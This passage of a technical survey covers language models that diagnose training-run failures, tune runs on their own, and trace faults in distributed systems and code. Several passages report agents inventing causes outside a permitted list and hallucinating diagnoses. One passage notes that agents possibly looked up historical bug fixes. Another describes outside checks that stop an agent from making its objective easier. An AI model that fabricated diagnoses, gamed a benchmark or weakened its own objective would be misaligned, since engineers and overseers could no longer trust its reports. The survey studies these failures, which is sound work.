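The comparison also needs a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no suitable published implementation, so Plumbline returned no verdict on its layers. If a framework runs the same code as the reference, a bug in that code affects both, and the comparison cannot detect it.

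Comparison works for models in use as well as models in training. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the intermediate results of the software that serves a model with those of a correct implementation. Its first diagnosis was right for 80% of real silent errors, and one of its first five was right for 88%.

Another approach replaces the reference with rules that correct training should obey. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers such rules automatically. It detected 18 of 20 real silent errors that the researchers had reproduced. Ding and Zhan point out that such rules cannot catch a run in which each step is valid and only the objective is wrong.

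### How far logs can lead

Silent faults are a substantial share of the known bugs in training software. In *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022) classified 1,000 fixed bugs from four frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Of these, 51.4% caused a crash, while 24.3% were silent, producing wrong results or behaviour without a crash. Among the 551 bugs that showed up during training, 154 (28%) were silent.

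Those bugs date from 2018 to 2021, before most of today's large language models. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) examined 308 bugs in newer software for large models. Wrong output without a crash was again among the three most common symptoms. In one case, the software kept loading the same prompts. Both studies count only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so the true share of silent bugs is probably higher.

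In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 reports of failed training runs on a large commercial platform. The jobs used 941 processors on average. Engineers diagnosed 53.9% of the failures from the logs alone. For another 36.0% they also needed other data, such as processor use or lost network packets, and for the remaining 10.1% the logs were no help.

Even useful logs are hard to read, because the average failure produced 16.9 gigabytes of them. In a sample of 100 failures, only 54.8% of the messages that pointed to the problem were labeled "error", and many messages with that label were unrelated to the failure. Someone who pastes only the error lines into a chatbot would leave out almost half of the relevant messages.

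Jiang and colleagues' tool, L4, also handles this by comparison. It removes messages that also appear in earlier successful runs, then looks for machines and training steps whose logs differ from the others. It found 98% of the relevant messages, and 79% of the messages it selected were relevant. When the cause was a hardware fault, it ranked the faulty machine first in 65.8% of cases. L4 uses conventional statistics rather than a language model, and it cannot locate the faulty code when the cause is a logic error in the framework.

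These figures are weak evidence about silent failures, because almost all the failures in the sample were visible to users. The run had crashed in 57.5% of the reports, had never started properly in 21.3%, and had behaved abnormally in 16.6%, for example by hanging or slowing down. A user who didn't notice that a run had trained on the wrong tokens would have had no reason to file a report. The 53.9% is therefore best read as a success rate for visible failures, and the rate for silent ones is surely lower.

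Sometimes a log can be used to confirm a cause that could not have been found from the log alone. Wen and colleagues describe a run on eight machines that stopped because it had requested hundreds of gigabytes of memory at once. No line in the log named the operation responsible. The agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes and found the operation by reading the code. It then derived a formula for how much memory that operation should request, and the results matched all 16 requests in the logs exactly.

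### Faults that no reader of the logs could diagnose

A log can settle a diagnosis only if the possible causes would have produced different logs. In the wrong-mask example, the loss falls from 1.90 to 1.08, but correct training on harder conversations could equally produce that result. Even a more skilled person or model could not tell the two apart from this log. The same applies to a wrong chat template, noisy labels and a misunderstood task, unless the program also prints the training examples or someone measures the finished model against what the customer wanted.

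Some faults can't be seen in a run's log without something to compare it with. Wen and colleagues found that a resumed run of GLM-5.3-Flash had lost its count of completed steps. Its loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Similarly, an expert who knew the right starting loss could have noticed that something was wrong in the opening section's run with swapped rows and columns, but a starting loss that high has many possible causes.

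Rounding errors can be harder to notice. In one test by Wen and colleagues, 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed kept their old values, while the loss looked normal. The run stored its weights in a compact number format that, near 0.1, can only represent values about 0.0005 apart. An adjustment of 0.000005, the size of the learning rate in this run, is therefore lost to rounding. The loss can still fall because the remaining weights change, so the run would seem to learn a little slowly.

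Faulty processors can cause the same problem by returning wrong numbers without raising an error. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 such incidents in 35 million processor-hours at ByteDance. That is about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 processors, counting only incidents the monitoring system caught. A single wrong result may barely change the loss because it is diluted among millions of correct ones. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues therefore compare two runs bit by bit instead of comparing their losses.

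Other faults arise after the training log ends. Software converts a trained model to another format before people can use it, and two frameworks left out one of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's tables during this conversion. The training log of such a model can be entirely correct. If a user reports that the finished model performs badly and provides only that log, a chatbot that blames the learning rate or the conversion is guessing, even if the conversion is the cause.

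## Letting the model adjust a run by its own diagnosis

A person who asks a chatbot about a training run still decides whether to follow its advice. Several recent systems remove that step by having a language model read the measurements during the run, diagnose problems and change the settings itself. A wrong diagnosis then does lasting harm, because the resulting change affects the measurements the model uses for its next diagnosis.

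### How the loop works

*AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) describes a typical design. At regular points in the run, a program gathers the current settings, the recent losses, and the language model's earlier decisions with their results into a summary. GPT-5.4 reads the summary and assesses the run's condition. It then either does nothing or picks a change from a list the researchers fixed beforehand, and it records a prediction of the effect. A smaller model turns the decision into a command, and an ordinary program checks the command against preset limits before applying it. Training continues in the meantime. The next summary shows what happened after the change.

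The checking program tests only whether a change is within the limits, not whether the diagnosis behind it is correct, so it accepts harmful changes as well as useful ones.

In an invented example of how an error can build up, a network underfits because its learning rate is too low, and its loss has barely moved from 0.66. At each reading of the loss, a language model can halve the learning rate, double it or leave it alone. It wrongly attributes the flat loss to steps that are too large and keep overshooting, so it halves the rate. For simplicity, the example assumes that the loss falls between readings in proportion to the learning rate.

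| Reading | Learning rate | Fall in loss | Loss | Loss if the rate had stayed at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.005 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.000125 | 0.0025 | 0.6225 | 0.580 |
| 5 | 0.0000625 | 0.00125 | 0.62125 | 0.560 |

The model halved the learning rate because the curve was flat, but each halving makes the curve flatter, so every reading seems to confirm the diagnosis. Smaller steps also make the loss less noisy, which can look like an improvement. If the halving continues, the loss will fall by a total of 0.04 and never drop below 0.62, however long the run lasts.

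The table also contains evidence against the diagnosis. If the steps had been too large, the first halving should have made the loss fall faster, but the loss fell half as fast. A model given only the latest losses can't detect this, but one that is also given its own past changes might.

### Tuning between runs

Researchers first used language models to choose settings between runs. Settings such as the learning rate are called hyperparameters, and people usually tune them by training repeatedly with different values. In *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023) described a task to a model, trained with the settings it proposed, told it the resulting loss and asked for the next settings. With ten trials per task, GPT-4 Turbo beat random search on 26 of 32 tasks. GPT-3.5 beat random search on 14, and the better of two conventional methods,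 which build a statistical model of past trials, did so on 18.

Later comparisons are less favourable. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, point out that such systems often start from a default configuration that a person chose. In their tests on eight datasets, the default alone averaged 88.7% accuracy on the data used for tuning. The language model's proposals raised that by 0.4 percentage points but brought no improvement on held-out data. On one dataset, the model kept proposing settings close to the default, and more trials didn't help. It ended at 73.3%, while random search reached 82.4%.

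*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can also fail to learn from their own earlier trials. Some settings made training run out of memory and crash. Two methods based on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, were shown every earlier crash, yet 48% and 61% of their trials still ran out of memory, about the same as random search (56%). Two conventional optimisers, which keep a running estimate of where good settings lie, ran out of memory in 11% and 16% of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it could edit the training code, and almost matched the best conventional method. The best results came from a conventional optimiser that shared its running estimates with Claude Opus 4.6.

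### What a summary adds to a log

One explanation for such failures is that the numbers the model needs to compare are hard to find in the log. In the invented example, the model would have to find five learning rates and five losses among thousands of lines, subtract the losses and compare the results, which an ordinary program does without error.

Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025), in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, built such a program for small models. After each trial, it reports the distance to the target, whether results are improving or stagnating, and what changed since the previous trial and with what effect. It also lists the values already tried for each setting and marks unexplored ranges. The language model must then name the main problem, such as overfitting or underfitting, choose the one setting most likely to address it, and explain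 why.

The researchers ran ten trials per task, repeated the process five times, and compared summaries with raw logs. The table gives average scores in percent. The figures for random search and GPT-4 come from an earlier study, so comparisons with them are less direct.

| Task | Raw logs | Summaries | Random search | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 56.0 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Topics of scientific papers | 75.5 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
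| Everyday images | 81.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| Butterfly images | 69.7 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 85.9 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| Clicks on recommendations | 80.7 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.1 |

The small model did worse than random search on all six tasks when given raw logs, but better on five when given summaries. The gains were large on the butterfly task and small on the house price and click tasks. Current frontier models probably need less help, but the study did not test this.

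A summary can also pass on a mistake. If it labels the invented run "stagnating" and leaves out the learning rates, it hides the one pattern that contradicts the diagnosis.

Larger models also benefit from seeing the results of their changes. In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) let agents adjust 30 published machine-learning experiments five times each. Qwen3-32B improved 60% of the experiments when it saw the results of each change and 50% when it didn't. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ended with better settings than it started with on 23 of the 30. Some agents found good settings early and then abandoned them.

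### Systems that intervene during training

In *Interactive Training*, Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025) had a language model adjust the learning rate of a training run. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a learning rate of 0.005, which is 500 times the starting rate in their normal recipe. OpenAI's o4-mini received the history of losses and learning rates, and could answer only "Double", "Half" or "Same", with a short explanation. Reaching the normal starting rate would take about nine halvings. o4-mini lowered the rate, and the run recovered.

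The invented example uses the same three choices, but halving the learning rate ruined that run and was right here. The researchers compared o4-mini only with a run that kept the excessive rate, so a much cruder method might have done as well. *Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (2025) describes one, a fixed rule that adjusts the learning rate whenever the loss changes. Without any diagnosis, the rule did better than the usual schedule on language models.

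Rao and Advani gave their system more settings to change. They trained a small network on 2,000 children's stories instead of 20,000 so that it would overfit. Without intervention, the run ended with a validation loss of 1.971. When GPT-5.4 could adjust the settings, the loss ended at 0.900, which is 54.3% lower but still above the 0.663 of a run with all 20,000 stories. GPT-5.4 raised dropout and weight decay, the standard remedies for overfitting, and lowered the learning rate. It intervened at only nine of 57 opportunities across three runs. Rao and Advani acknowledge that stopping the run early could also have limited the overfitting.

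The second experiment is more informative because GPT-5.4 could not have solved both versions with the same habitual fix. A simulated robot arm had to learn to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The settings made the arm reckless in one version and too cautious to learn well in the other. GPT-5.4 received the same instructions for both.

| Starting settings | Safe successes without GPT-5.4 | With GPT-5.4 |
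|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 12.1% | 76.4% |
| Too cautious | 41.3% | 70.5% |
| Healthy | 69.5% | not tested |

GPT-5.4 cut the arm's main learning rate in the reckless runs and raised it in the cautious ones. In 74% of its interventions, the measurements fully matched its predictions. As with forecasts of loss curves, a correct prediction does not confirm the diagnosis behind it.

Rao and Advani also repeated the reckless version once without the record of past decisions. GPT-5.4 intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the record. It kept raising the penalty for collisions and reducing the arm's exploration before the earlier changes could show an effect. The arm still learned, but less well, with a safe success rate of 65.6%. The changes compounded as in the invented example, though a single run can't show how common this is.

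### LLMZero and the misread measurements

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains language models by reinforcement learning in stages. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.5 examines the measurements and plots, writes a diagnosis, and chooses new settings and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to continue from. The system keeps every checkpoint, so it can return to an earlier one and try something else. On four tasks, its final scores were 6–15% higher than those of grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting.

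Fang and colleagues found that language models routinely confuse two measurements with similar names. `pg_clipfrac` is how often the training algorithm holds back an update because it is too large, while `response_length/clip_ratio` is how many answers the system cuts off for reaching the maximum length. A model that confuses them might respond to truncated answers by making the updates smaller instead of raising the length limit. The researchers therefore added human-written descriptions of 12 measurements to the prompt, including a statement that these two are unrelated. They report no test without the descriptions, so it isn't clear how much these help. Descriptions can also only prevent confusions that somebody has already noticed.

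People checked the observations in the diagnoses that led to the best result on each task and found them all correct, but the conclusions Claude drew from them were not always right. On music-theory questions, Claude saw that the network was learning quickly and tightened five settings at once to keep it stable. That stage used 162 processor-hours, and the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. At the next stage, Claude concluded that the updates had become too cautious and reversed the main changes, and the score rose to 83.0%.

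Fang and colleagues report that 11 of 13 changes improved the validation score. But those 13 came from the most successful paths, which the system selected from 58 stages, so the figure overstates how often changes help.

A validation score can also rise after a bad adjustment. On science questions, Claude tightened the settings after an unstable stage, and the validation score rose from 62.0% to 62.2% while the score on separate test questions fell from 59.3% to 56.3%. The network's answers had become much less varied. Claude could not see the test score, but it noticed the loss of variety and loosened the settings again. The final test score was 58.5%, below the earlier peak.

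The result also depends on which model makes the diagnoses. In a smaller experiment on the music questions, the system scored 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 55.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The default settings, with no search, scored 44.0%. The test had only 200 questions, so Haiku's lower score could be chance, but the experiment showed no gain from using it.

### Runs whose obvious diagnosis is wrong

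None of these three groups deliberately gave its system a run whose obvious diagnosis was wrong. Zhang, Lu and Deng knew that the learning rate was too high, and they asked their system only about the learning rate. Rao and Advani induced every failure they tested, and say their experiments do not represent the failures that occur naturally in large runs. The obvious diagnosis was correct in each of these tests. LLMZero's mistakes on the music and science questions are better evidence because nobody planned them, but they came from Claude's own changes to runs that had started out healthy.

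*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes the kind of case that is missing. Further training improved a language model on nearly every test but lowered its score on a set of reasoning problems by 47%. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, so the obvious diagnosis, that it had become worse at reasoning, was wrong. The training program had left the end-of-text token out of the loss, much like the faulty mask that Plumbline found in GLM-5.3-Flash.

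A system that can change only the learning rate, dropout and similar settings cannot repair such a fault. Rao and Advani acknowledge this limit of their design. The language model can leave the run unchanged, but any remedy it tries will change settings that did not cause the fault.

### What limits on the changes protect against

Rao and Advani restrict each setting GPT-5.4 can adjust to a fixed range and limit how far a single decision can move it. GPT-5.4 also can't change the training code, the network's design or the definition of success. *ATTUNE* (2026), an agent that makes training faster, has similar restrictions. Checks outside the agent block any change to the training objective and determine which measurements count. Without them, an agent could speed up a run by giving it an easier objective. Plumbline goes further and requires a person to approve the agent's plan.

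Limits also help prevent crashes and wasted computing time. Rodrigues and colleagues deliberately corrupted 40% of a model's proposals, for example with values outside the permitted range. A simple filter eliminated the failed trials and cut wasted computing time by about a third, but final accuracy stayed the same. *SOLAR* (2026) adjusts the learning rate with a trained controller instead of a general-purpose language model. It bounds every change and returns to the last safe checkpoint when the loss jumps sharply.

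Neither kind of protection would rescue the invented run, because every halving is a small, permitted step and the loss never jumps. A minimum learning rate of 0.00025 would stop the halving at the third reading, but the loss at the fifth would still be 0.615, compared with 0.621 without the minimum and 0.56 at the original learning rate.

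## Finding the cause of failures in large software systems

A large online service produces thousands of sets of curves, compared with one for a training run, because it consists of many smaller programs, also called services, that send requests to one another over a network. One fault can set off alarms throughout such a system, so root cause analysis partly involves working out which alarms to ignore.

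### What the agent has to search

Engineers use three main kinds of data to find the cause of a failure. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as requests per minute or memory use. A trace follows a single request from one service to the next and records how long each step took and whether it failed. Logs are the lines of text that programs write as they run. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) point out that the most useful log entries are often rare and buried among routine messages.

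A failure in a large software system can leave more records than anyone can read. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 incidents from eight public datasets, in which researchers, competition organisers or drill teams introduced the faults on purpose. Each incident has between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of records. An agent therefore writes a query, reads the result, decides what to look at next, and repeats. A query for recent errors leaves out every service that has stopped producing records, so the agent's first few choices can lead it to miss the cause.

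Faults usually spread in the opposite direction to requests. If service A calls B and B calls C, a fault in C makes B's calls fail, and then A's. The first alarm often goes off at A, which customers use directly, and the agent has to trace the failure back to C.

### A cascade whose noisiest service is not the cause

In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, the frontend of a demonstration web shop calls the cart service, and cart calls the inventory service to check the stock. The fault is in a routing entry in Kubernetes, the software that runs the services. The entry should match the running copies of inventory but matches none, so cart's requests to inventory fail.

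| Measurement | Before the fault | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cart's error rate | 0.017 | 0.325 |
| "Connection refused" lines in the log of one copy of cart | 43 | 609 |
| Inventory's requests per minute | about 1,450 | none after the first 30 seconds |

Cart reports many errors because a program records its own failed calls. Inventory reports none because no requests reach it. Anyone who ranks the services by errors will blame cart, but restarting cart would not help, since the routing entry would still match no copy of inventory.

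Bi and colleagues gave this case to several agents, all running GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. One agent could write its own database queries. Counting the failing calls led it to cart. It then searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines in which inventory had refused cart's connection. Next, it looked up inventory's requests per minute and saw that they had dropped to zero. After 31 queries, it correctly named inventory as the cause.

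Two agents designed specifically for root cause analysis identified the cart service as the cause. Flow-of-Action, which follows written procedures, labeled the problem a "microservice incident". That label matched a general procedure with no step for reading logs, and the agent settled on cart in the first round. mABC traces the chain of calls from the alarm. It looked at a minute when the inventory service had already stopped receiving requests, so its trace ended at cart.

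Older statistical methods did no better. NSigma ranks measurements by how far they have risen above normal. Inventory's requests had fallen, so NSigma ranked that measurement second to last out of 373.

### Restating the consequence

CloudIR-Bench is a collection of 950 public incident reports by Tran and colleagues. Unlike an agent that can query a system's records, a model tested on it receives only the title and a short summary of an outage. The researchers removed any sentence that gave away the cause, and the model has to write the cause in its own words.

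One report concerns an outage in July 2022, when Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads requests across machines. The model's answer was a failure in the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This only repeats the complaint and adds a guess, but it scored well on the usual automatic measures.

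Those measures compare the wording or meaning of the answer with the official cause. Tran and colleagues explain that official causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the consequence and B is the cause. A is usually in the summary, so a model can copy it and get credit without identifying B.

A wrong diagnosis can score higher than a correct one on ROUGE-L, one of the measures in the benchmark. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and its common form divides twice the length of that sequence by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the official cause is "File uploads failed due to a load balancer change". The wrong answer "File uploads failed due to a database fault" shares six words with it and scores 12/17, or 0.71. The correct answer "A load balancer change" shares four and scores 8/13, or 0.62.

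BERTScore, the measure that compares meanings, barely separated the eight models, which all scored between about 77 and 82 out of 100 on every company's reports. The researchers also read 375 answers from three of the models and found 26.4% correct, but only seven answers matched the official cause precisely.

Those three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1) are now old, but a newer one would have the same problem with the file uploads. Nothing in the summary distinguishes a load balancer from a database, so a model should abstain. The three models abstained in only 16 of the 375 cases, and the researchers counted those as incorrect.

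### How agents lose the trail

Agents that can query the records also make recurring errors. *Beyond Fault Localization* analyses 5,000 investigations of faults in a demonstration train-booking system. The researchers traced how each fault had spread so they could check each step an agent took as well as its final answer. They ran one general research agent on 500 incidents with each of two models and classified the errors in every wrong diagnosis. The agent named the right service in 90.0% of incidents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79.2% with Qwen3.5-Plus. The table shows how common some of the errors were among the wrong diagnoses, each of which can contain several.

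| Error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong diagnoses) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 wrong diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread which side of a call a measurement described | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Invented a cause outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Trusted the loudest signal | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early suspect despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
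| Never compared the incident with a normal period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Dropped a source of evidence after a failed or empty query | 0% | 12.5% |

The cascading failure in the web shop could easily lead to at least two of these errors, because the cart service produces the strongest signal and the inventory service produces none, which makes it look healthy.

Qwen more often failed to collect the evidence, while Claude more often collected it and misread it, or filled a gap with an invented cause. Claude was right more often overall, but the table implies that it returned an invented cause in about 41 of its 500 investigations, compared with about 21 for Qwen. A more accurate model can therefore still produce more hallucinated diagnoses. This comparison covers only two models and one agent design, so it may not hold for others.

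The agent was also less accurate when the fault was further from the alarm. With Qwen, its accuracy fell from 85.5% at two steps to 57.1% at five steps, while with Claude it fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%. With both models, incorrect investigations took more rounds of queries than correct ones, so searching for longer did not solve the problem.

Even a correct answer can rest on weak evidence. Each agent also had to draw the path along which the fault had spread. The researchers scored the links in that path with an F score, and no agent averaged more than 0.67, even on incidents where it had named the right service. They cite a similar result from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where the rate of naming a correct service was 76.0% but the rate of following a verified path to it was only 61.5%. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on faults in data systems, calls a right answer without supporting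 evidence a "lucky guess". An engineer who receives one cannot tell it from a wrong answer.

Riddell and colleagues tried to separate poor reasoning from poor searching. They ran 48,000 simulated failures, giving six open models ready-made alerts and a map of the system so that the models did not have to search raw records. GPT-5 then checked 3,073 of the models' reasoning records for the 16 types of failure in the researchers' catalogue and found about five types per record.

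Four types of reasoning error were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one explanation early, repeating the same reasoning, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and not revising a claim after contrary evidence. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is only a correlation, and a hard case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. A separate study of newer models working from raw records also found cases where models kept an early suspect despite contrary evidence, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to small models.

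Accuracy tended to rise when Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts from traces. With those alerts, the models had concentrated on which service called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. Withholding metrics, however, made it harder to find the faulty component, and withholding logs made it harder to name the type of fault.

### What current agents achieve

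Bi and colleagues compared specialised agents with much simpler set-ups on their 90 incidents. They counted an answer as correct if the first component listed was the cause. Each figure in the table is an average across up to three mid-priced models (GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5).

| Set-up | How it investigates | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | General coding agent that writes its own analysis | 77.2% |
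| Database agent | Model writes its own queries | 72.8% |
| Single call | Model reads one package of selected evidence | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action | Follows written procedures | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | Main agent consults expert agents | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | One model plans, another writes the code | 43.3% |
| NSigma | Statistics, no language model | 38.9% |
| DecompRCA | Program picks up to 15 suspects, model ranks them | 28.5% |
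| mABC | Agents with different roles vote | 15.6% |
| Random choice | | 5.5% |

The first three set-ups leave the reasoning to the model, and the first two also let it choose what to look at. In the five specialised agents, the surrounding program fixes some of the steps, including at least a tenth of the calls to the model in mABC, about half in Flow-of-Action and the only one in DecompRCA. A fixed step can exclude the true cause before the model can consider it. DecompRCA's shortlist contained the true cause in only 57.8% of incidents, so even a perfect model could not have identified it more often.

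The explanation is plausible but unproven, because Bi and colleagues did not remove the fixed steps from any agent to see whether it improved. Their test also put Flow-of-Action at a disadvantage, since it was designed to choose a procedure based on the fault type given in the alarm. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away part of the answer, and with GPT-6 Luna the agent fell back on the general procedure in 69 of the 90 incidents. Flow-of-Action still did best on the 12 incidents from one of the eight datasets.

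*Beyond Fault Localization* supports the same conclusion, however. Three general agents that were free to keep investigating were right in 78–80% of incidents, while five specialised agents using the same model were right in 43–53%. Both results are for models from 2026. The fixed procedures may have helped the weaker models that many of them were designed for.

Stronger models do better still. Codex reached 87.0% with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 88.9% when the model was set to reason for longer, which cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes per incident. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the most capable models, so the best agents probably score higher.

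The weaker model gave less consistent answers when the test was repeated. Codex with GPT-6 Luna was right in 62%, 69% and 76% of incidents on three attempts. In around a third of incidents, it was right on some attempts but not others, compared with 7–8% of incidents with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Models also differ in how often they abstain. Inside mABC, GPT-6 Luna declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 incidents, mostly in datasets with few or no traces, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an answer in 85 of 90. Each model was right in about 21% of the cases it answered, with 18 correct answers out of 85 for Haiku and 10 out of 47 for Luna. Haiku still scored 20.0% overall and Luna 11.1%, because the score counts an abstention as a wrong answer. An engineer would much rather have an abstention than a wrong diagnosis, and Haiku gave 67 wrong diagnoses to Luna's 37.

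### From the service to the code

Once engineers know which service is at fault, they may still have to find the faulty code. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. An agent receives the bug report, any attached logs and the source code from before the repair, and has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people marked these blocks for each bug, and the median block is only four lines long.

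GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 13 models, found 86.1% of the faulty files but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks, and 46.0% of the blocks it named were right. Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly, finding 71.8% of the faulty blocks, and 49.0% of the blocks it named were right. As with GPT-4's lists of suspects in training programs, someone following these diagnoses would look at more wrong places than right ones.

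The wording of the bug report made a large difference. Among bugs without a usable traceback, the best model found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% when the report named none of the faulty code. The second group makes up more than a third of the benchmark.

Jiang and colleagues trace many failures to what they call tunnel vision. One example is a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that many distributed systems use to keep shared information consistent. ZooKeeper's servers choose a leader and copy its data. In this bug, one server restarted and replayed a change that the others had never received, so its data no longer matched theirs. The bug report is mostly about choosing a leader, and agents tended to go straight to `quorum`, the folder with that code. The main fault was one folder up, in a function that shuts a server down but keeps its old data in memory.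 Agents that searched only inside `quorum` could not find that function, and they put together a coherent explanation from the code they could see.

Of the 124 runs the researchers examined, only 26 ended with a diagnosis in files other than the first two the agent opened. An agent that opens the right file first has no reason to move on, so this doesn't prove that agents stick with their first choice even when it is wrong. But in the ZooKeeper case, the first folder was a poor indicator of where the fault was, and the agents rarely left it.

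Small differences in a search can have the same effect. In another ZooKeeper bug, both successful and failed runs opened the log that contained the decisive error. The successful runs searched it for "Exception", while the failed runs read particular lines or searched for messages about choosing a leader, and found unrelated errors.

The researchers also used six bugs to test whether a diagnosis helps an agent repair the code. The agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1% with no diagnosis, and 0% with a poor one. Six bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis.

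### Why the benchmark scores differ

The best results in these studies range from 3.5% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what evidence they supplied.

| Study | What the model receives | What it has to name | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Title and summary of an outage | The cause, in its own words | 27% correct |
| Riddell and colleagues | Alerts and a map of the system | Component and type of fault | 31% in a small system, 3.5% in a larger one |
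| *Beyond Fault Localization* | Records from one demonstration system | A service | 90.0% correct |
| Bi and colleagues | Records, with the period of the incident marked | A service, a copy of one, or a machine | 88.9% correct |
| Jiang and colleagues | Bug report and source code | Blocks of code | 72.6% of blocks found |

The models differ too. Riddell and colleagues used only open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). The 31% came from one of the smaller ones. That score is poor, but random guessing would have scored 2% on the same system.

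Guessing correctly is much easier on some datasets than on others. RCAEval has faults in only five services per system, so someone who knows which five can guess the right one 20% of the time. Among Bi and colleagues' incidents, the same agent, Codex, was right in 90.1% of those from RCAEval but only 52.8% of those from a 2022 competition, so a score on one dataset is weak evidence of performance on another.

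Knowing when a fault began also helps, because an agent can then compare the incident with a normal period. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that OpenRCA, a widely used benchmark with 335 incidents, gives neither the time of the fault nor a period known to be normal, so the agent has to infer both. Bi and colleagues included some of the same incidents, but they marked when each incident occurred and left out those without a clean period beforehand. This probably makes the incidents easier to diagnose than in the original benchmark.

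Another weakness of public bugs is that the answer may be online or in the files. Jiang and colleagues scanned the agents' work for the original bug numbers, a sign that an agent might be looking up the historical repair. The scan flagged 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4, and four after the researchers removed all later changes from the code's history.

The answer key can also be too narrow. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses that found none of the marked blocks. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, but four explained the failure correctly and identified a different point where someone could have prevented it.

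The choice of incidents probably affects the scores most. Bi and colleagues examined 542 incidents and rejected 194, including 56 because neither a language model nor an automatic check could find any evidence of the fault in the records. This is sensible for comparing agents, since nobody could solve those cases except by luck. But engineers meet incidents like these, and the right response is to abstain. A benchmark that excludes them can't measure how often an agent would name a cause anyway.

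## When the user suggests the wrong cause

In the ZooKeeper bug, a report that focused on leader election led agents to the wrong folder. A user can mislead a model more directly by naming the wrong cause in the question. The model then has to notice the mistake before it can help.

### Questions that contain a diagnosis

Suppose a student trains a random forest that overfits, notices only its bad score on new data, and asks a chatbot, "How do I fix underfitting?" The chatbot might suggest deeper trees, fewer limits on their growth and more informative columns. This is sensible advice for a forest that underfits, but here it confirms the student's mistake, and some of the changes will make the overfitting worse. If the reply begins "Your model underfits because its trees are too shallow", the chatbot has also hallucinated a diagnosis based on the student's error.

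A request for code can also imply a diagnosis. The student in the opening section who asked ChatGPT for standardisation code didn't say that the scale of the columns was causing the low score, but had little other reason to want the code. A wrong diagnosis implied this way is easy to miss because the request is clear and the code is correct.

### Leading the chatbot or following it

That student was one of the eight in *Who's the Leader?*, in which Bo and colleagues also studied who was steering each conversation. They classed a participant as leading ChatGPT when the participant asked a specific question that followed from a plan, such as which random forest settings matter most. They classed a participant as "led by" ChatGPT when the participant asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code, and followed the suggestions.

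Four of the five top scorers led in at least half of their exchanges. Participants who followed ChatGPT were more likely to act on its advice when it was wrong (over-reliance), while those who led were more likely to ignore good advice.

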